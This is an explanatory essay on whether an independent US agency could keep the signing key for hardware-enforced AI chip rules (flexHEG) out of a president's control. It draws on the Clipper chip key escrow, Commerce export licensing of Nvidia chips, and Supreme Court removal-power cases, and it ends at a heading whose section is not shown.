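# Can an Independent Agency Keep Control of AI Chip Rules Out of a President's Hands?

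## How AI chip rules are updated, and what insulation is meant to do

AI chips are specialised processors that companies and governments buy by the thousand to train and run artificial intelligence models. A regulator can limit who buys the chips but has little technical control over how owners then use them. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that would store rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run (the long computation that produces a model), and block work that broke them. AI changes fast enough that these rules would need updating after the chips had left the factory. Someone would need *update authority*, the power to decide, sign and issue new rules for AI chips to enforce, or to refuse to sign them. A chip would check that rules were genuine by their digital signature, which is made with a secret cryptographic key called the *update key*.

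Whoever controls the key has a say over every computer built on those chips. Could any domestic body, especially in the United States, keep the key from a president determined to have it? The traditional American answer would have been an independent agency, whose heads the president could dismiss only for stated reasons. The Supreme Court made that option much weaker on 29 June 2026, when it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for such agencies, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, though it upheld the Federal Reserve's protection in *Trump v. Cook*.

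### The sealed chip

The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, conceived it, and ARIA, a British public research funder, commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as adding two things to an ordinary AI chip.

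One protection is a tamper-resistant enclosure around the chip and its memory. Sensors detect intrusion, for example by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine conducting mesh in the wall, which changes if someone drills through it. If they detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys. It can also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

The other is a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer inside the enclosure. Data and instructions pass through it on their way into and out of the AI chip. It can count the operations that went into a model, encrypt what leaves the chip, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Its makers can configure it for verification only, so that the owner uses it to prove claims to others, such as that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. They can also configure it to enforce a ruleset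 by stopping forbidden work before it happens, and the authority to update it matters most in this configuration.

The enclosure is the weaker half of the protection. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that nation-state attackers can probably break the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A president has a nation-state's resources, and many of the chips are in his own country. But his technicians would have to break the enclosures one by one, whereas a valid signature works on every chip at once, so the signing key is the better target.

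FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the idea, expressed the belief that a consolidated effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne could point to one prototype, which measured a chip's power use at high resolution but was far from a sealed processor able to halt a training run. A year later, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) graded 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility. It placed on-chip metering, including flexHEG, in the "requires R&D" category, which is for plausible ideas without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take about four more years. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*,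 an essay by two of the flexHEG authors for a US think tank, asks for about $30 million and three years to reach a mature prototype.

Some of the parts FlexHEG needs already exist in commercial products. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), trusted execution environments (protected areas in which a processor runs code that the host system cannot read or alter) have spread from ordinary processors to Nvidia's AI chips, with trust anchored in the vendor's hardware. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. These features protect a customer's data from the cloud company that hosts it, but FlexHEG has to withstand the chip's owner, who has the machine on site and plenty of time to tamper with it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

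### From a decision to a running rule

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The secret key makes signatures; the matching public key, which anyone may have, checks them but cannot make them. Phones and laptops already use this method to reject software that the manufacturer did not sign. In flexHEG the factory would load the public keys of the authorised signers into the guarantee processor, and a rule change would then go as follows:

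1. Those entitled to decide agree on the new rule.
2. Engineers write it into firmware, the low-level software of the guarantee processor, and compute a hash of the file, a short string of data that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Signers use their secret keys to sign.
4. Data-centre operators load the signed file. Any channel will do, so a site with no internet connection can receive it too.
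5. The guarantee processor computes the hash again and checks each signature against its stored public keys. It skips unknown signers and counts nobody twice. If it finds at least *k* valid signatures from the *n* authorised signers, it installs the new rules, and otherwise it keeps the old ones.

The numbers *k* and *n* are design choices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting one numerical setting within a fixed range might need fewer signatures. They also point out that an update can change how the chip accepts later updates, including who may sign them. A president who obtains enough signatures once can therefore remove everyone else from the list of signers, and the lawful signers then have no technical means of undoing this.

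For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a basic scheme in which *k* equals *n*, so every member of a small set of named approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign any change. Each set of rules has a *rule lifetime*, after which it expires unless someone renews or replaces it. Their example is three months, though the first versions might last one month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly. When a clock on the device shows that the rules have expired, the chip either locks down or falls back to a minimal *baseline ruleset*. A smaller number of signatures, such as a majority, can extend the current rules, so that one approver cannot halt the system by refusing to sign.

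Expiry is meant to make owners install new rules, since an operator who disliked an update would otherwise leave it uninstalled. It also lets whoever signs the renewals shut chips down by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues observe that this is the only dependable way to turn a chip off remotely, because an owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a "stop" message, but cannot produce a signed renewal himself.

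How strong this power is depends on the number of approvers. The arithmetic for the basic scheme, with extension by simple majority, is short:

| Approvers | Signatures needed for a new rule | Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals that block a new rule | Refusals that let the rules expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The top row shows a purely national system with a single key. One body could impose rules, block them, and shut down every chip in the scheme by doing nothing for three months.

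Aarne and Petrie worry about a version of this problem among states. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign extensions for them, while its own kept running. Letting a majority of approvers grant extensions reduces this danger. But if the threshold is very low, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules exist. One remedy Aarne and Petrie suggest is to lock each approver's secret key inside its own guarantee processor, which would stamp a serial number or a time on everything it signed. They leave the details to further research.

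What happens at expiry matters just as much. A baseline ruleset might let small, weakly connected clusters of chips run anything, and let larger ones run workloads that an authority had already approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. With a generous baseline, a refusal to sign would interrupt advanced AI development but leave hospitals and banks with working systems. However, nobody could reliably force a repair if the baseline contained a loophole. They expect early versions of the technology to have no baseline, so early chips would probably lock at expiry, and the power to withhold a signature would be greatest when the institutions around it were newest.

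### Deciding, keeping the key, and signing

Lawyers might say that a commission "holds" update authority if a statute gives it the right to make chip rules. An engineer would ask where the key is. Neither answer is complete, because update authority has three parts, and one body may or may not have them all:

- the legal right to decide what a rule will be
- possession of the update key
- control of the staff and machines that sign.

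Organisations commonly keep valuable keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs files on command without revealing the key. One agency may house the module while another agency's employees operate it, and the people with the legal right to decide what it signs may never see the module or its operators.

Suppose that a commission votes three to two against relaxing a limit on training runs, but an executive department houses the signing module, and a technician there signs the relaxed version anyway on his secretary's orders. Every chip will install it, because the signature check tests only whether the right key signed the file, not whether a lawful vote authorized it. A court may declare the update void a month later, but the chips will go on applying it until it expires or somebody signs a replacement. If the commission instead approves a rule and the technician declines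 to sign it, no chip will apply it.

Dividing the three parts can therefore protect a system or expose it. Separate bodies can check each other if the chip requires a signature from each. If there is a single key, whoever controls the module and its operators does not need the rest. Secret use of a key is also hard to rule out. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove that a signature exists by showing it, but proving that a signer has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key.

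### What insulation can protect

*Insulation* means the legal features that limit a president's control over an office. The best known is *removal protection*, also called for-cause protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. Under at-will removal, by contrast, the president can dismiss an official for any reason or none. Other features include long staggered terms, which keep a new president from filling every seat at once, and separate funding, which spares an agency from requesting its budget each year.

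Insulation is meant to prevent *executive capture*, in which a president or other head of government gains the use of update authority for his own ends, against the purposes or limits set by law. Examples include a president using the key to exempt his own projects from a statutory limit, or letting a critic's chips expire. It is not capture if a president persuades Congress to loosen the chip rules, or gets a friendlier majority by filling seats as terms end, because the law permits both.

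The features just listed protect officials and budgets. That helps secure the first part of update authority, the right to decide, but does little to protect a sealed module in a basement. For most agencies, even the protection of the right to decide is now in doubt. Under *Slaughter*, the executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives to the president includes enforcing a statute against private parties, and enforcing rules on chips that companies own looks very much like that.

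### Five routes to capture

A hypothetical five-member US chip commission has one update key. Its rules expire after three months, and one of them caps the size of training runs. A president who wanted to use the commission's authority would have five ways to do so.

The president could try *replacing the holder*. He dismisses three commissioners and appoints loyal successors, and the new majority signs an update that lifts the cap for a data centre working on his own projects. Removal protection directly addresses this route.

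*Directing the holder* means that the president leaves the commissioners in office but orders them to send each draft update to the White House and sign nothing without approval. If he can dismiss them at will, they may comply without his ever having to do so. But an order can also bind officials he cannot easily dismiss, if the law requires them to follow it or they believe it does.

*Paralysing the holder* requires only inaction. If the president leaves three seats empty, the commission lacks a quorum and nobody can authorise a renewal. Within three months the chips lock, and their owners plead for an emergency arrangement, which the president is ready to offer on his own terms. If the designers had chosen a permissive baseline, the same vacancies would instead free the chips from part of the cap. In both cases, the rule lifetime determines how soon this happens. A shorter lifetime gets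 urgent fixes onto the chips sooner but leaves a disabled commission less time to recover.

The fourth route, *seizing the key*, bypasses the commissioners. Officers enter the building, take the security module and compel the operators to unlock it. The commissioners keep their titles and salaries and have a good legal case, but by evening the chips have a new list of authorised signers that excludes the commission.

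Finally, the president could *bypass the holder by compelling someone else*. Many chips already contain components that accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, and the factory will load the approvers' public keys into each flexHEG device. The president could therefore order the manufacturer to load a different public key into all new chips. If the design lets the manufacturer turn off the checks on old chips with its own firmware signature, the president could order it to do that too. Either order would get around the commission without taking its key or replacing its staff.

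Removal protection closes the first of these routes and makes the second harder. It does not prevent a raid or an order to a manufacturer, and it cannot make a president fill a vacancy.

### The designers' answer to abuse

Aarne and Petrie write that a global system for controlling computation would have significant potential for abuse, and that some configurations would give the governments in charge power they could use for their own interests. Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG included a technical safeguard in which the rules would restrict all later rules, so that no future signer could, for example, make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was most likely infeasible, at least at first, because programmers would have to define terms like "backdoor" exactly in a formal language and enforce the definitions in a bottom layer of firmware that nobody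 could ever correct. They add that those with the power to set rules might not choose to restrict themselves anyway.

A simpler restriction is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. It would stop a captured signer from imposing harsh new rules on his opponents, but he could still loosen rules that stood in his way, and honest signers could not tighten rules when a new danger appeared.

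The surest protection would be to give up enforcement through the chip. Petrie and colleagues think the spirit of the original idea probably survives best in chips that only verify, with no forced updates, and Aarne and Petrie argue that such chips would not add much to governments' ability to abuse their power. Nobody can switch off a verification-only chip by withholding a signature, but it also can't be used to stop a forbidden training run. A government that wants the chip itself to prevent violations will want someone to have the authority to update it.

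For chips that do enforce rules, the main safeguard is that several states must approve new ones. If the United States, China and the European Union must all sign, an American president who controls the American key cannot issue a new rule alone. He can still veto any change, and he and one other approver can let the rules expire for everybody. Aarne and Petrie suggest further limits, such as keeping the mechanism off personal devices, confining any agreement to genuine threats to international security, and writing protections into national laws or even constitutions. They also argue that governments that come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology will impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEG could make it more private and more multilateral. That may be a sound argument for building the chips, but it gives little help in choosing who should hold an American key.

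Foreign consent would also be no check on a president who wanted to use the authority at home. One mechanism that Aarne and Petrie discuss is an operating licence, a signed permission for a single device, which the government of the country where the device is used might issue. That government could let one company's licences lapse while its competitors kept theirs. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the risk and propose that a licence from any one of several major states might be enough, so that a company refused in Washington could apply elsewhere. Few governments seem likely to agree to that for chips on their own soil.

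Timing widens the gap. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path to adoption that starts with US export controls and commercial demand for security, and reaches international governance only later, perhaps after a serious incident. So the US government might be the only one with a key for some years.

Other writing on the subject also tends to focus on the international level. For instance, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes placing chip-level checks under a multilateral body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Aarne and Petrie come closest to the domestic question in a footnote about an alternative scheme in which states vote. They note that a state's votes could go to several independent representatives, each free to vote differently, but that states would probably have an incentive to force them to vote as a bloc. The basic scheme treats each state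 as a single signer and does not specify which office in Washington would keep the key.

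## Executive departments as holders: the Clipper chip and today's export controls

The June 2026 rulings changed little for executive departments. Presidents could fire cabinet secretaries at will long before *Slaughter*, and the protection that survived in *Cook* covers only the Federal Reserve. If Congress gave the update key to a department, or named no holder and let a department take on the role, the holder would have no protection from the president.

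Two cases show what can happen when executive departments are the holders. In the 1990s the Clinton administration stored the secret keys to the Clipper encryption chip in two departments, and critics doubted that the two were independent holders. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used a bureau of the Commerce Department to decide which AI chips may go to China, and at what price.

### One key in two halves

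The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It scrambled telephone calls with SKIPJACK, a classified cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, had spent ten years developing. Buyers would get encryption that the government certified as secure. In return, the government would keep a copy of every chip's key so police and intelligence officers could still listen in when the law allowed. Officials called the arrangement *key escrow*. In *The Metaphor Is the Key*, a legal study of the scheme, Froomkin (1995) called the term something of a misnomer because the escrow mainly benefited the government, not the owner of the key.

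A Clipper key let its holder listen to calls made through a chip, whereas an update key would allow changes to what a chip does. With either key, the government holds a secret that gives it power over privately owned chips, and somebody has to decide which office will keep it.

Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit key, which the designers decided to split between two *escrow agents*. The raw chips went from the factory to a vault-like room of the kind the government uses for classified documents. Each agent supplied a list of random numbers, and the keys came from combining the two lists. Each agent then received a disk that listed the serial numbers and, beside each one, an 80-bit segment of that chip's key.

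The two segments formed the key through an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose a key had only four bits, 1011. If one agent held 0110, the other would hold 1101. The first agent could learn nothing about the key from 0110 alone, because the key could be any of the 16 possibilities, depending on the other segment. Cutting the key in two would have been much weaker, because each agent would have known 40 of the 80 bits and could have found the rest by trying about a trillion combinations.

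This scheme had *n* = 2 and *k* = 2 in the notation of the flexHEG designs, so neither agent could act alone.

### Who the agents were and when they released a key

One set of segments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Attorney General Janet Reno announced the choice in February 1994, saying that both bodies could keep sensitive information safe and respond quickly when a wiretap ran into encryption. NIST was also responsible, under the Computer Security Act of 1987, for standards protecting unclassified government computer systems, as its deputy director told the Senate (Kammer, 1994, *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*). None of these reasons concerned independence from the president.

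The agents followed the Attorney General's procedures for releasing keys. At the start of each call, a Clipper telephone sent a short string of data that contained the key for that conversation under two layers of encryption. An officer with a wiretap order recorded the call and removed the outer layer with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips, which revealed the chip's serial number. She then sent the number to both agents and certified that she had legal authority, usually a warrant. Each agent sent back its segment of the chip's own key, and she combined the two segments to decrypt that conversation and any later one on the same chip. Her equipment was supposed to delete the chip's key when the warrant expired, but Froomkin found that someone had to delete it by hand on the only model then in use.

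The agents had no duty to check whether a certification was true, but they required a good deal of paperwork and kept detailed records, which Froomkin expected to discourage rogue requests from field officers. Splitting the keys between two departments also protected them against burglary and bribery, since a thief would have had to succeed in both. All of these safeguards guarded against people who ranked below those making the rules.

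### Why critics counted one holder

Froomkin pointed out that a president could get the keys without breaking the rules. The release procedures were internal directives that the Attorney General had issued without public notice or comment, and they gave the public no rights. The president could therefore tell her to change them secretly so that the agents had to deliver keys to anyone he named. Froomkin's example was a future version of the "plumbers", the covert White House unit of the Nixon years. The unit would violate the wiretap statute if it used the keys to listen to calls, but the agents who handed over the keys would not have violated any law or rule.

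The heads of both agencies also served at the president's pleasure, so he could dismiss one who refused an order, though an official has little ground for refusing a lawful one. The chip needed two segments, but the president could order the release of both. This is directing the holder, one of the five routes to capture, and it works equally well on two holders if both have the same superior.

A published regulation would have made this somewhat harder. Froomkin recommended, as a quick fix, that the Commerce and Treasury secretaries each issue one, giving the agents a legal duty to refuse any release the rules did not allow. He had the Watergate cases in mind. In *Nader v. Bork* (1973), a federal court held that firing the special prosecutor was illegal because a Justice Department regulation protecting him was still in force. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court treated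 a similar regulation as binding until the executive revoked it. A president can have such a regulation revoked, but he has to do it openly. Until then, officials have a legal reason to refuse, which might give the holder of an update key a few days' delay.

There was also some doubt about NIST's independence from the NSA. Congress had passed the Computer Security Act partly to keep the NSA from controlling civilian computer security. Soon afterwards the two agencies signed a memorandum that let either of them refer certain disputes to the secretaries of commerce and defence, and from there the disputes could go to the National Security Council or the president. A 1989 addition limited these appeals to proposed research in new areas, and both agencies said that neither had ever made one. A more basic problem was that the Clipper plan did not expressly bar the NSA from keeping its own set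 of keys. Update keys would raise the same worry, because a copy made at the outset would work as well as the original and the official holder might never know about it.

People whose keys leaked could have sued whoever tapped their calls illegally, but apparently not the escrow agents, even if the agents had been careless or had ignored their own procedures. In 1994 Congressman George Brown introduced a bill that would have let victims claim against the government for wilful unauthorised disclosure, but Congress adjourned soon after.

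Much of this weakness arose because the administration launched the programme without asking Congress for a statute. It published Clipper as a voluntary technical standard for federal purchasing, and the Justice Department bought 9,000 Clipper telephones with money from seized assets, which it could spend without a congressional appropriation. Congress therefore never set the agents' duties in law, so a court had no statutory duties to enforce against them.

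### The search for an outside holder

The administration had its own doubts about the agents. Days after Reno's announcement, Vice President Al Gore reportedly told a small group that the plan had serious flaws and that he would prefer some part of the judiciary, or perhaps trusted private agents, to hold the keys. In written answers to the Senate, NIST said a working group was considering organisations outside the cabinet departments as alternative agents, but that the administration was not reconsidering its commitment to key escrow itself.

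Some cryptologists also favoured the courts. Froomkin agreed that the ideal holder would closely resemble the federal judiciary, but thought it a close question whether judges could constitutionally do the job. Private agents might post bonds and obtain certificates from the Attorney General, but he saw no particular reason to think them less corruptible than the Justice Department. Spreading key segments among many of them would, however, limit the damage from any one leak.

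For the long term, Froomkin recommended that Congress create independent agencies specifically to hold the keys. He conceded that opinions differed on how much job security the Constitution allowed their heads, but thought that independent status would at least make it politically harder for a president to dismiss someone he found insubordinate. *Slaughter* has since removed most of the legal protection that recommendation relied on. Froomkin also described holding the keys as an executive function, which today would be an argument for the president's power to dismiss whoever holds them. A statute could still give such an agency a clear charter, published procedures and a secure building of its own. Those would have been improvements on Clipper, but they would not protect the agency's heads from dismissal.

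The administration changed course in July 1994, when Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, an opponent of Clipper, that it would explore alternatives developed by industry. Markoff (1994), in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology*, called this an abrupt and significant reversal. A change of holder did not satisfy every critic. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, published the letter in its newsletter and, in the same issue, rejected the premise that government and industry should design key escrow systems at all (EPIC, 1994).

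In August 1995 the government proposed a successor plan, "software key escrow", under which private companies would hold the keys and exporters who accepted the scheme could sell somewhat stronger encryption abroad. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin 1996) describes the conditions the government had drafted by December for the companies holding the keys, known as escrow agents. Each agent would have to employ someone with a "secret" security clearance and carry insurance against errors, and agents in the United States would have to be mainly American-owned. The government would therefore still have decided which companies could hold the keys. By mid-1996 Froomkin doubted that the plan was viable.

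Clipper failed because the public refused to buy it, although the Defense Department adopted a card built around a sister chip for a messaging system with a projected two million users. No court ruling or act of Congress stopped Clipper, and the constitutional weakness that Froomkin identified was never tested. Private buyers could decline the chip because the scheme was voluntary and other encryption was available. If the law required update mechanisms in all advanced AI chips, buyers could not choose chips without them, so poor sales could not settle the question of who held the key.

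### The bureau that licenses AI chips

Commerce is again the department with the most relevant authority, this time over AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, decides which commercial goods with military uses need an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control such exports, and the Secretary of Commerce does most of this work on his behalf, in consultation with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The bureau can add a type of chip to a control list, require licences for a destination or a use, and put foreign companies on its Entity List, which bars anyone from shipping to them without permission. It can also tell a single manufacturer by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The president can dismiss the under secretary who runs the bureau at will.

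These powers are broad and quick to use. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and it took effect three days later. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China. The rule also requires licences, with exceptions, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Eastland reported in *Business Standard* on 4 December 2026 that Commerce acted at the direction of two other parts of the executive branch, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

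The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to require licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which therefore stayed on the books for many months with little effect. If the chips themselves had enforced the limits, a new administration could not have simply ignored them. But with a department as holder, the new administration could have signed a replacement on its first day.

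Courts have little role in this system. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the government's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people normally sue over arbitrary agency decisions. The exemption also covers the usual requirements for public notice and comment, though the bureau often invites comments anyway. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted wholly outside the law, and it gets a formal hearing before the government fines it. But it ordinarily can't ask a judge to overturn a licence refusal just because it thinks the refusal unreasonable. If Congress added update authority to the bureau's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the same exemption would presumably apply to decisions about what rules a chip enforces.

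### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to stay below the performance limits in US export rules so that it could sell the chip in China. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 now needed a licence, which in practice stopped sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump, the government said it would grant licences. In August Trump announced that, in return, Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

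The H200 was a bigger concession because it is much more powerful and was never designed to meet the export limits. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government's share this time was 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China.

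The government may have chosen a tariff for legal reasons. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for handling licence applications. Taking a percentage of export revenue in return for a licence looks like an export tax or a licence fee, while an import duty at least has a different form. Even if that distinction is legally weak, the company with the most obvious right to sue also wanted the licences, so it had good reason to pay without objecting.

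A president who loosens export controls because he thinks the older policy was mistaken is using a power that Congress gave him, which is not in itself executive capture. There was also a case for the sales on the merits. Huang argued that shutting Nvidia out of China would give its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market, which The Business Times calls the strongest argument against tighter controls. The payments are harder to defend, because Congress wrote the Act to serve national security and foreign policy, and taking a share of revenue does not make a chip safer in Chinese hands. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has also raised a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval, though that timing does not prove an exchange. The two decisions do show how directly a president can control chip policy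 through a department. Trump personally negotiated the price of the H20 licences, and no official in the bureau had the legal standing to overrule him.

The public learned the scale of the licensing only on 19 November 2026, when a House committee chairman released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips and Alibaba's was 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues note that none of the approved chips had shipped by May and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. The licences therefore gave China fewer chips than the totals suggest, but for six months the public had no way to judge the licences.

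With an update key, a president could have kept bargaining after the sale. An export licence gives the government most of its leverage before delivery. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, the government can refuse the next shipment but cannot easily switch off the chips already delivered. If those chips needed a renewal signature every three months, whoever controlled the signature could ask for new terms at each renewal, from American customers as well as Chinese ones.

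### Two bills in the defence package

By late 2026 many members of Congress wanted to take some of this discretion away. Huang's resignation in November and his return 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board, added to the pressure. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The White House had contributed provisions to the second but had endorsed neither. On 4 December Eastland reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put both acts into the final bill with minimal changes. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so its chances were good. The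 year before, however, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a similar measure.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would, according to Eastland, bar exports of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version, circulating in November, that would make the ban permanent and extend it to remote access. The final text will have to resolve the difference. The bill would also treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales by letting Congress block licences, although under the arms-sales model the president can veto a resolution to block one.

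A ban of this kind limits a president more firmly than a new committee or a second signature would, because it leaves less for the licensing office to decide. Congress could do the same for chip rules by writing a maximum or minimum into law and letting the keyholder adjust only the details. Someone would still have to enforce the limit, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, as reported, gives that job to the Commerce Department.

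The Chip Security Act deals more directly with the hardware. It would have Commerce require that advanced AI chips sent abroad include a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory, so that the government could detect and prevent diversion to China. Commerce would set the requirement, and manufacturers would presumably build the mechanism. Nvidia had earlier joined other companies in calling such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but it has acted before any such law required it to. On 30 November, according to Eastland, it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which reports where processors are so that US officials can audit them.

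Neither bill, as reported, would give anyone the power to change the rules that a chip enforces. Licences control who receives a chip and location checks give information about where it is, but neither can cap a training run or lock a processor when a rule expires. The Chip Security Act could still lead towards update authority. As introduced in May 2025, it also required Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. If chips had to include those mechanisms, somebody could disable or limit a chip after sale.

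Location software also needs its own updates. If Commerce accepted a manufacturer's product as the required mechanism, the department would decide what the product had to do, but the manufacturer would probably hold the key that signs the updates. Legal authority and the key were also separated in the hypothetical chip commission whose signing module was in somebody else's building. Here, though, Commerce answers to the president, and he could try to control how the key is used through the department's regulations or by pressuring the company.

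## The Federal Trade Commission and the end of removal protection

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, in 1914 to police unfair business practices, and made it harder for a president to control than a department. The five commissioners who run it serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the statute let the president dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress first used this design for a railway regulator in 1887 and later repeated it for dozens of agencies. Until 2025, anyone drafting a law to create a chip commission would probably have copied the design too.

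In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that limit in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which also concerned the FTC.

### The postmaster and the commissioner

The US Constitution lets the president appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent. Apart from impeachment, it does not specify who may dismiss them or why.

The first major case on the president's power to remove officials was *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent to remove certain postmasters, but Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Myers sued for his unpaid salary, and the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to dismiss the people who carry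 them out. His reasoning went well beyond the dispute, because the 1876 law required Senate consent but did not limit the president's reasons for firing a postmaster.

William Humphrey was a conservative FTC commissioner who had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression". Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and fired him two years into a seven-year term, in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for his pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice George Sutherland wrote that *Myers* covered only "purely executive" officers. He thought the FTC was different because it investigated and reported for Congress, advised courts on remedies, and filled in the details of a general legal standard, duties he called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".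 He added that someone who holds office only as long as another person wishes cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person.

Within weeks, the House responded to the ruling by amending the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, to include the same protection. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958) the Court unanimously applied *Humphrey's* to a commission that settled compensation claims from wartime prisoners and internees.

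### Four cases that weakened the precedent

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld, seven to one, removal protection for the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate senior officials and whom the Attorney General could remove only for good cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist set aside the "quasi" labels and asked whether the protection stopped the president from doing his constitutional job. But he conceded in a footnote that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. Sutherland had said the agency exercised no executive power, and later justices used the footnote against his ruling.

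In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Court considered a board that supervises the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss the board's members, and only for cause. Everyone in the case assumed that the president also needed cause to dismiss the commissioners, although their statute contains no such rule. The Court held, five to four, that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. It struck down the board members' protection but left the board in place.

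*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause during a five-year term. A law firm under investigation challenged that restriction and won, five to four. The Court made dismissal at will the general rule, with exceptions for some multimember expert bodies and for junior officers with limited duties. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the bureau by making it a multimember commission, a design that would have protected the leaders of a chip agency for six years.

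In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule, seven to two, to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Defenders of the director's protection from removal argued that the agency was smaller than the consumer bureau and sometimes acted more like a private manager of the two companies than a regulator. Justice Samuel Alito replied that judges are badly placed to rank agencies by importance. The Court also refused to void everything the agency had done, because the directors had been validly appointed even though their protection from removal was invalid. A chip rule issued by a commission with the same invalid protection would therefore probably stay in force unless an owner could show that the protection itself had harmed him.

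### The dismissals of 2025

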